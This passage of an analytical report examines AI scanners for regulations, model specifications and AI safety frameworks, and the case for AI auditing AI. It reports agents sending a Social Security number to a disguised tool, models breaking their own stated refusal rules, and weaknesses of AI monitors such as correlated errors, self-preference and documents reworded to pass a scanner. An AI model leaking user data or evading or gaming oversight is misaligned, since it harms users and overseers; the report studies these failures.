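These percentages are a poor measure of how well a scanner works. One change to the rules on access to state highways accounted for 21,684 of the 89,000 requirements the state counted as cut or streamlined. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told VPM News that a government could remove a quarter or more of its pages of regulation without much economic effect if nobody read those pages.

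It is unclear what became of the tool's findings. The contract called for agencies to receive recommended wording and an economic analysis by the end of the summer, but VPM News could not confirm with Bull's office that they had. Neither the state nor the company appears to have published an error rate or the number of findings that agencies accepted. More than a year later, a state watchdog found that Virginia had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*).

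### Scanning laws before they pass

A scanner could do more good before a law passes, when legislators can fix a conflict by amending the bill. There is little evidence that governments do this systematically. In their policy brief, Surani and colleagues suggest that tools like STARA may help legislative staff see how a bill would affect existing law, but they report no trial. Vulcan's tool drafts new rules, which is a separate task from checking a draft against all existing law.

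The closest thing to a real case is Melgar's use of Claude on the San Francisco ordinance, but nobody measured how accurately Claude read it. The ordinance shows what such a check might catch. Comparing the draft with the current code would have revealed that the equal pay reports were already gone, and comparing it with its official summary would have given the clerk the list she or he needed of changes the summary left out.

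### Who decides that a rule is redundant

The main objection to these projects is that calling a rule redundant is often a political judgement. A scanner can find a law that requires a report on newspaper racks, and a city can check that it has no racks left, but these checks can't determine how often the city should audit its use of surveillance technology. San Francisco's ordinance changed that audit from yearly to every five years, which Supervisor Jackie Fielder opposed on civil liberties grounds. Melgar supported most of the changes but voted no, telling the Board that getting rid of reports involves "policy decisions", as Mission Local reported.

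Officials in both places reply that people make those decisions. Bull agreed at the GW event that policymakers must have the final say and that AI should only supply research. In San Francisco, the Board's president, Rafael Mandelman, argued that many of the reports go unread, and that staff who skip a pointless one are technically breaking the law. The city attorney's office also notes that it left 64% of the reports unchanged.

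The reply is sound about the scanner's role, but it assumes that decision-makers can follow what they are deciding. STARA made it easier to find hundreds of reports but did not shorten the debate over each one, and the city put the results into a single vote. Calvillo proposed splitting such legislation into "bite-sized ordinances". The consultation was also narrow. Departments advised on reports about their own work, and Supervisor Shamann Walton complained, in remarks quoted by the San Francisco Public Press, that "everyone but the public" had been able to weigh in.

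Virginia's comparison with other states raises the same problem, though it is harder to see. Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, argued at the GW event that data alone cannot show whether stricter or looser rules are better. Bull answered that if a state with looser rules has no complaints and no evidence of harm, the stricter state has good reason to review its own. This is a fair reason for a review, but a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety if nobody has been collecting the data. One of Virginia's earlier changes, made without AI, allows steeper and narrower stairs in houses. Philip Agee, a professor of construction at Virginia Tech, told VPM News that governments rarely study the effects of such changes afterward.

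Mandel was more worried about a 2025 bill in Congress to amend or rescind federal regulations that AI models identify as outdated or redundant. He thought it would bypass Congress's own role in rule-making, and the officials' assurance that people make the final decision would then be much harder to rely on.

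## Checking AI developers' behaviour rules and safety commitments

AI developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A model specification describes how a company's models should behave, and a safety framework sets out how the company will limit severe risks from them. Researchers have used language models to find contradictions and gaps in a model specification, with some success. There is much less evidence that language models can grade safety frameworks as well as human experts do, because hardly anyone has published a test. To check whether a company follows either document, a scanner also needs records of what the company and its models did.

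### Stress-testing a model specification

Two principles can seem compatible until a request brings them into conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) therefore generated such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's conversations with users. Three language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict, along with versions in which the user clearly favours one value. In one of these versions, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that a move to cloud computing is certain to halve IT costs, with no caveats. The process produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

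Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to score the twelve real answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores for whichever of the scenario's two values divided the models more. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

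The method is based on the idea that if models trained on the same specification answer a question very differently, the specification probably didn't settle it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave three judge models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and had them check the answers of five OpenAI models against it. The researchers flagged an answer if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

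| Answers from the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | Scenarios on which the five disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| None flagged | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the last row as the best sign of a flaw in the text, because if five varied answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. The percentage in that row is 4.6 times higher when the models disagree. It rises from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

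Much of this rise occurs simply because flagged answers of every kind are more common when models disagree. Among scenarios with at least one flagged answer, all five were flagged in 4.6% of the random cases and 6.2% of the high-disagreement ones, a much smaller difference. Disagreement is a good way to choose which scenarios people should review, but it is weak evidence that the specification is at fault.

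Some of the conflicts are convincing when read individually. In one, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Helping may breach the safety rules, but refusing breaches the principle "assume best intentions". The specification did not list this risk among its restrictions, so it gave no way to choose between them.

The method can also miss a problem when the models agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification's principles include factual accuracy, but also a willingness to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". It also included an example in which a model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Zhang and colleagues found this conflict through the compliance check, not through disagreement among the models.

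The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and agreement among the three was only 0.42 by kappa. In one case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Gemini rated the refusal compliant because the rules allow polite pushback, while Claude rated it a breach because the rules allow a model to transform text that the user supplies. Zhang and colleagues use such disagreements to find unclear wording in the rules. They give examples, but do not estimate what share of the flagged scenarios reveal a real flaw.

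Scenarios built around a hard choice can also make a model's priorities look firmer than they are. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values but also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these two answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This is a bigger problem for ranking a model's values, which Zhang and colleagues also did, than for finding gaps in a text.

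OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, so some of these conflicts may no longer exist. Researchers could find out by rerunning the test with the new text and current models.

### Sixty-five criteria for a safety framework

A safety framework governs decisions made by a company's executives, who can't be tested on 400,000 invented dilemmas, so assessors have to judge the text directly. In the most detailed example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

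Twelve companies were each scored on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. Each score is between 0% (the company does not mention the subject) and 100% (exemplary), and comes with quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. The frameworks ran to just over 100 pages, and the explanations ran to more than 100,000 words.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would score 51%. The criteria describe an ideal based on much older industries, so a low score doesn't mean that a company lags behind its peers. On some criteria, every company failed. For example, none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

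To match this work, a scanner would have to search the whole framework as well as judge the passages it finds, because many of the low scores reflect something missing. It would also have to explain each score well enough for the company to challenge it.

The human scores are an imperfect answer key. The team discussed them until few disagreements remained, so the results don't show how closely two assessors working separately would agree. Some of SaferAI's figures are also inconsistent. Its results table gives G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, 38% for risk governance, while the discussion gives it 42%. OpenAI's score is 35% in one place and 39% in the other. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

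### "We will pause" and "we may consider pausing"

Stelling and colleagues give discretionary wording a lower score than a firm commitment, because one purpose of a framework is to fix decisions before a crisis. Suppose that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the required safeguards are not ready. Two companies have written different sentences for this situation:

- "We will pause training until the safeguards are in place."
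- "We may consider pausing training."

A company that promises to pause training breaks its promise if it carries on. A company that says it "may consider" pausing cannot break its promise, because "may" makes the considering optional and "consider" makes the pausing optional.

SaferAI did not grade these sentences, but on its scale the first might score 75%. It specifies the action and the condition for resuming, but not who decides or what happens to models already in use. The second might score 10%, which SaferAI gives when a company barely acknowledges a subject.

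Real frameworks are harder to grade. Four companies shared the top score for pausing, which was only 50%:

- OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at a critical level of capability, but did not cover the withdrawal of models already released.
- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about models in use.
- Meta committed to stopping development, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from its promise.
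- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

xAI's sentence is much closer to "we may consider pausing" than OpenAI's is, yet both companies scored 50%. Wording is only one part of the grade, and another assessor could reasonably have separated them.

A scanner can't reliably judge how firm a commitment is by counting "may" and "will". "We will consider pausing" commits a developer only to considering a pause, while "staff may not release the model" is a firm ban. A clause elsewhere can also override a firm commitment. In the policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A scanner has to connect the two passages to judge either one, as with defined terms in a privacy policy.

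SaferAI's 34% score applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges. The index draws on SaferAI's indicators, but a panel of independent experts assigns the grades. The panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B- and OpenAI's a C+.

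### Why the wording now has legal weight

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that kept training after writing "we will pause" might be liable, but a violation would be very hard to prove if the company had written only "we may consider pausing". The law therefore gives companies an incentive to keep their commitments, but also to make them vaguer.

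Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, and a vaguely worded one may not meet them.

According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a developer in California has 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification. Signatories of the EU Code must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Neither rule requires a list of every commitment that changed.

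Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, covering 710 commitments. The companies had published explanations for eight of the revisions. A reader could not have identified 252 of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions (64%) from the explanations alone, although the explanations mentioned the general subject of about half of the 252. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

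One of these changes was to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". A scanner that compares versions could easily detect that the number was removed, but one that reads only the current framework could not.

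### Few tests of language models as graders

Zhu's study is also one of the few published tests of language models on safety frameworks. A Claude model labelled all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Two other Claude models separately labelled a sample of 50. Their labels closely matched the final ones on whether a commitment had materially changed (alpha of 0.94 for one model and 1.00 for the other) and on the type of change (0.92 for both). Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the company had disclosed the change, in the cases where disclosure was in question.

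Those results are encouraging for the narrow task of spotting a weakened promise. However, Zhu wrote the labelling instructions and settled the disputes, and nobody else labelled the commitments by hand. The agreement shows that Claude models apply the instructions consistently, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute had five open models compare AI safety policy documents on 15 topics and rate their similarity from 0 to 5. Three experts rated two of the document pairs. On average, the models' ratings were between one and two points away from the experts', a large gap on a six-point scale. The experts mostly agreed with one another, but they had seen the generated summaries and comparisons before rating, which may have made their ratings more similar. Both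 pairs consisted of government documents, which contain few commitments like those in a company's framework.

Marino and colleagues found much closer agreement on EU AI Act documents, but those were short fictional excerpts, each judged against a single article. Nobody appears to have tested language models against SaferAI's 780 scores, or against expert grades of system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's capabilities and safety tests. The first test would be easy to run because SaferAI has published its scores and reasoning. Those scores might be in a model's training data, though, so it would be better to have people score the latest frameworks and keep the results private until the test is over.

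### What the text cannot reveal

A company's framework can score well even if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A simple comparison with xAI's published documents would have revealed this lapse, which is not visible in the framework itself.

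Outsiders cannot detect some omissions. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. The public version, from August, described the work as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

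In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A scanner looking for contradictions would have found nothing wrong with the public sentence, because 1.97 is less than 2. Given both versions, even a fairly weak language model could have detected that one was less certain than the other. The obstacle was a lack of access to non-public material, and most of that obstacle remains. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

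A model's description of its own safety rules doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compares the rules that four models stated across 45 categories of harm with 47,496 observations of their behaviour. Models that said they would always refuse a type of request often complied with it. Reasoning models were the most consistent, but they failed to state a rule for 29% of the categories.

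### Checking an agent against its privacy policy

A few tools compare documents with conduct directly. AudAgent, which Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) describe in *AUDAGENT*, runs on a user's computer and checks whether an AI agent handles personal data as the provider's privacy policy allows. It works in four steps:

1. Four language models separately turn the policy into records. Each record gives a type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent then combines the four versions by majority vote.
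2. While the agent works, AudAgent reads the traffic between the agent, its language model and outside tools, and picks out sensitive data such as email addresses.
3. It compares each use of the data with the records. If the policy lets an email address go only to one named service, sending it anywhere else is a violation.
4. It shows the violation to the user, or blocks the action.

In one demonstration, a user added a rule against sharing personal email addresses with outside tools, then asked an agent to complete a friend's contact details. AudAgent flagged the agent's attempt to include the friend's email address in a web search.

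Zheng and colleagues also gave four agents a US Social Security number. All four refused to enter it into a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the agents using Claude and Gemini sent the number without warning the user. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. None of the four companies' privacy policies specifically protected such numbers, so the experiment revealed a gap in the policies rather than a breach of them. AudAgent could block all four agents, but it relied on a built-in rule to do so.

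Translating policies into records is a weak point. Claude listed 20 types of data for Google's Gemini policy, but only 12 of them had the agreement of at least two of the other models. Gemini missed three types in Anthropic's policy. Vague wording is also an obstacle. OpenAI's policy says the company considers "a number of factors" in deciding how long to keep data, and Zheng and colleagues could not turn that into a rule. Such a tool would fail on a safety commitment like "We may consider pausing" for the same reason.

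### Turning legal duties into automatic tests

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) bases its 43 automatic checks on the EU AI Act rather than on a company's promises. The checks run before and after a company releases a new version of its system. Each check passes or fails, and records the evidence and the relevant article of the Act.

The Act often gives no number to check. Article 15, for example, requires "appropriate levels" of robustness. Paul and Nandy have the company declare the numbers and justify them, then calculate the standard it must meet:

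```text
required pass rate = the higher of:
    the minimum for the field
    the company's documented pass rate − the drop it allows
```

Suppose a company reports in its documentation that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks. The company allows a drop of 5 points, and the minimum for the field is 85%. The chatbot must then resist at least 90% of attacks. The company could make the test easier by allowing a bigger drop, but an assessor would see that choice and could object.

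Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two company systems that human experts had also audited. The checks reproduced all eight of the experts' findings on an advice chatbot and all four on a marketing-text generator. The chatbot audit took 72 hours by hand and 18 hours with the checks, including 14 hours of human review of the failures.

A document alone was not enough in one case because the company rebuilt the chatbot's library of reference documents every week without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of invented answers on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody updated the fact sheet describing the system. The automatic check detected the first rebuild because the library no longer matched the version the company had assessed.

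The check also flagged the staff's daily review of 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 answers as far too small to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. The number of answers needed depends on what "detect" means. If it means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers a day would be enough, nine more than staff reviewed. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, staff could need to review about 370.

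Matching all 12 findings is a good result, but the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to about 75%. Paul and Nandy don't say whether whoever wrote the checks already knew what the auditors had found. They acknowledge that what they count as a "failure" depends on how they read the Act.

Nobody appears to have built a similar tool for safety frameworks. Such a tool would need the results of a developer's dangerous-capability tests and a record of its training runs to check a promise to pause. Developers rarely publish either in full, so they would have to run the tool themselves or give an outside auditor the kind of access METR had.

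## The case for using AI to audit AI

The argument for having AI audit AI systems and the documents that govern them rests on five premises:

1. There is more code and documentation than people can review.
2. AI review is accurate enough to help.
3. The auditor's mistakes differ enough from those of the system it audits.
4. Somebody acts on the findings.
5. The auditor answers to someone other than the audited party.

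The argument needs all five, since even an accurate audit changes nothing if everybody ignores it. Supporters differ in how far they would go. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) calls for automatic checks that small companies and outside evaluators can afford, but warns that audits alone cannot produce accountability.

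### More code than people can read

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied both the writing and the review of code at a mid-sized software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's proposed code changes were labeled as AI-written. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read.

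The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which could mean that the lost human attention had added little. But He and colleagues caution that many defects do not lead to reversals. Nobody has a reason to reverse a change if the vulnerability it introduced is dormant, and one of the bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox this year was 15 years old.

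The data from public projects are less alarming. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. However, often the only person who looked at the code was the one who had told the agent to write it. Agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depending on whether that person counts as a reviewer.

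*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally. Among contributors running fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. People therefore have too much code to read where AI use is heaviest, including at AI developers, but not yet everywhere.

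The argument that there is too much for people to read is much weaker for governance documents. The twelve safety frameworks that SaferAI graded ran to just over 100 pages in total, which one person can read in a day or two. But the records needed to check whether a company follows its framework can be too numerous to read in full. For example, staff at the company that Paul and Nandy studied read 50 of their chatbot's 12,000 answers a day.

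### Whether AI review helps

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code that other models had written. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that such critics caught more bugs than people working without help. Evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone. This result is the most important to the supporters' case because it compares people with and without AI help, but the model is now more than two years old.

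Much of the later evidence comes from testing models alone or asking developers for their opinions. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), one developer thought an AI would probably spot a race condition (a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations) that a person would never find in three minutes. Others worried that false alarms would distract from real problems.

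*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), is among the strongest critiques. They gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 2,180 finished pieces of code to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was matched with a correct one that the same model had written for the same task. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the ten were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

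Two features of the test explain much of the difference between this result and the record of scanners whose findings are mostly real. First, agents had submitted all the wrong code as finished, so the sample contained only mistakes that an agent had already missed. Second, the reviewers had to decide whether the code did everything its specification required, whereas a vulnerability scanner looks for particular kinds of fault, which it can often confirm by running the program. Judging whether a safety framework is adequate is closer to the task at which the ten models failed.

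The accuracy an AI reviewer needs depends on what it replaces. If nobody would otherwise read the code, an AI that catches a fifth of the errors is an improvement, as long as its false alarms take little effort to dismiss. If it replaces a careful engineer, it has to catch at least as many errors as the engineer would. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI replaced part of the human review, and nobody measured how many flaws either kind of reviewer missed.

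### Two reviewers that miss the same flaws

A second reviewer adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws and that two reviewers each miss 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. When both reviewers have the same miss rate m and their errors have correlation r, it simplifies to:

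```text
share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)
                     = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9
                     = 0.055
```

With a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers together miss 5.5% of the flaws, more than five times as many as the independent pair.

| Correlation | Flaws both miss | Of the first reviewer's 100 misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.25 | about 33 | about 67 |
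| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and the models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. The researchers also read the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. The probes reduced the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate, since their errors were just as correlated.

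Pairing models from different families, the usual remedy, helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Improving accuracy can matter more. In the worked example, the same reduction in correlation cuts the number of flaws that both reviewers miss from 42 to 33, while halving one reviewer's miss rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 cuts it to about 29.

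Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

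Adding more reviewers has limited value for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the models reported a contradiction where none existed, which was also the most common model error on the privacy policies that Aryal and colleagues tested.

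When an auditor uses several models, the results depend on how the auditor combines their answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. An auditor looking for software flaws can instead keep every candidate and test each one. This is harder with a legal question or a safety framework, where no test can show which model is right.

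*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on code and documents. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a rival's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest rival, GPT-5.4, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A weaker rival, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Song also excluded some records of doubtful origin.

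An auditor can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. In an illustration with 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those. The auditor can prove that the models share an error in those 6 pairs. In the other 4, the models confidently give the same wrong answer, which the auditor can't distinguish from agreement on the right one.

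### Models that prefer their own work

A developer that uses the same model to write code and to audit it has a further problem if the model favours its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that graded answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked it. Models favoured answers from their own family by about as much. Hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

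Sceptics reply that much of the research on self-preference confuses bias with quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model is right to prefer its own answer to a weak model's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues avoided differences in writing style by having models judge selections instead of written text. The models' preference for their own selections disappeared when they did not know whose selection they were judging, but returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false.

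The medical study addressed the quality problem by comparing several models' rankings of the same answer, so its result is hard to dismiss. The size of the effect depends on the task, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference on a coding benchmark even when the judges had explicit criteria, especially for long answers. An auditor can limit its effect by removing authors' names, using another developer's model and requiring a working test for each finding. A model's preferences cannot change whether a program crashes, but they may still affect which flaws the model reports.

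### Checking rules that extend over time

Another way to avoid shared mistakes is to give part of the audit to something that isn't a language model. Alamdari and colleagues tried this on rules about the order of events, such as "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed". In their method, a language model reads each step of an AI agent's log and notes only which events occurred. A conventional program then updates the rule, keeping whatever remains to be done:

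```text
Rule:               at some point pick up the parcel, and later put it down
After a pick-up:    at some point put it down
After a put-down:   satisfied
```

The program reports a violation only when nothing that happens later could satisfy the rule. It therefore cannot find a violation of "every valid invoice must eventually be paid", because an unpaid invoice might be paid tomorrow. If the rule set a 30-day deadline, the program could detect a missed payment. Likewise, it cannot find a violation of an AI developer's promise to publish its test results if the promise gives no date.

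This logic-based method was more accurate than language models that read the whole log and looked for violations themselves. The result held for logs of agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated worlds. Even with a small model noting the events, the method matched or beat much larger models working as judges. Giving the judges a perfect list of events did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was keeping track of the rule over time.

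A separate test measured this difficulty with invented logs. Smaller models began to fail when two related events were about 10 steps apart. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps under a simple rule but became less accurate under a complicated one.

The comparison favours the logic-based method in one respect, because the researchers produced the correct answers by running the same method with perfect event labels. The test would therefore not reveal a mistranslated rule. The language model can also mislabel events, as it did in roughly a fifth of cases in the delivery test. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But when a rule is precise and the log is long, it makes sense to have whichever model is available label the events and a program apply the rule, because the program does not lose track of earlier events.

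### Acting on the findings

A finding improves safety only if it leads to a repair. By November 2026, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found that those who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code.

Supporters can reply that agents will make the repairs too. Cuadron and Gupta tested part of this idea with series of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. Without feedback, agents completed 51% of the series on average. In a second group of runs, when an agent failed a hidden test, it received a single message that verification had failed and had one chance to fix the problem. Completion rose to 59%.

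The agents' repairs were unreliable, partly because the message did not specify what was wrong. For two of the models, naming the failed test once worked about as well as repeating the bare message three times. The repairs also broke working features in an additional 3% to 9% of the series. False alarms did little harm, since rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work lowered completion by at most two percentage points.

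This supports outside checking more than it supports AI auditors, because the message came from tests that developers had written. The same models judged finished code too poorly to have supplied it. An AI auditor would come closest to the conditions under which the agents did best if it provided a test or an exact location with each finding.

No agent can repair a safety framework in this way, because the company's executives decide whether to change its commitments. San Francisco's departments and legislators had to respond to STARA's list because the city attorney turned it into an ordinance. An audit of a developer's framework needs similar pressure behind it, such as a regulator that requires a response or a customer that refuses to buy without one.

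### Whom the auditor answers to

An AI audit's independence depends more on who runs the model than on who built it. A developer that runs a competitor's scanner on its own code still chooses what to scan, sees the results first and decides whether anyone else sees them.

| Auditor | What it can examine | Shared mistakes | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own scanner | Everything the developer holds | Probably the most | The developer |
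| A rival's model, run by the developer | Whatever the developer will send to a competitor | Probably somewhat fewer | The developer |
| A rival's model, run by an outsider | Public material | Probably somewhat fewer | The outsider |
| An outside evaluator with internal access | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Depends on its staff and tools | Both, by agreement |

A developer's own scanner is still worth having because it has the best access and can find problems before release, when they are easiest to fix. But outsiders have no reason to trust a clean result from it.

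An outside evaluator with internal access gives the strongest evidence, as in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses another example, METR's report on the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's system card. But the developer grants internal access and can restrict it. When a developer redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research, outsiders must take the evaluator's word for what the redacted parts contain, even if the company has good reasons to keep them from competitors.

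Laws that require audits can reduce this dependence, but companies can comply superficially if the laws lack clear standards and enforcement. Alamdari and colleagues cite research that found inconsistent audits, no widely adopted standards and limited access to models and data. An AI auditor makes each audit cheaper but doesn't improve access or enforcement. Cheaper audits could even make superficial compliance easier, if a company can run ten scanners and publish only the most flattering report.

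### Writing to please the scanner

A developer that knows which scanner will check its document can run the scanner first and revise the text until the warnings stop. Some of these revisions would improve the document, such as adding a deadline to a commitment that the scanner flagged for lacking one.

The developer can also satisfy the scanner without committing to anything. Suppose a scanner checks whether a promise to pause training includes an action, a condition and a decision-maker. It would flag "We may consider pausing training." The developer could replace this with "We will pause training if our safety committee determines that the risk is unacceptable." The new sentence has all three elements, but the committee can avoid a pause by never making that determination.

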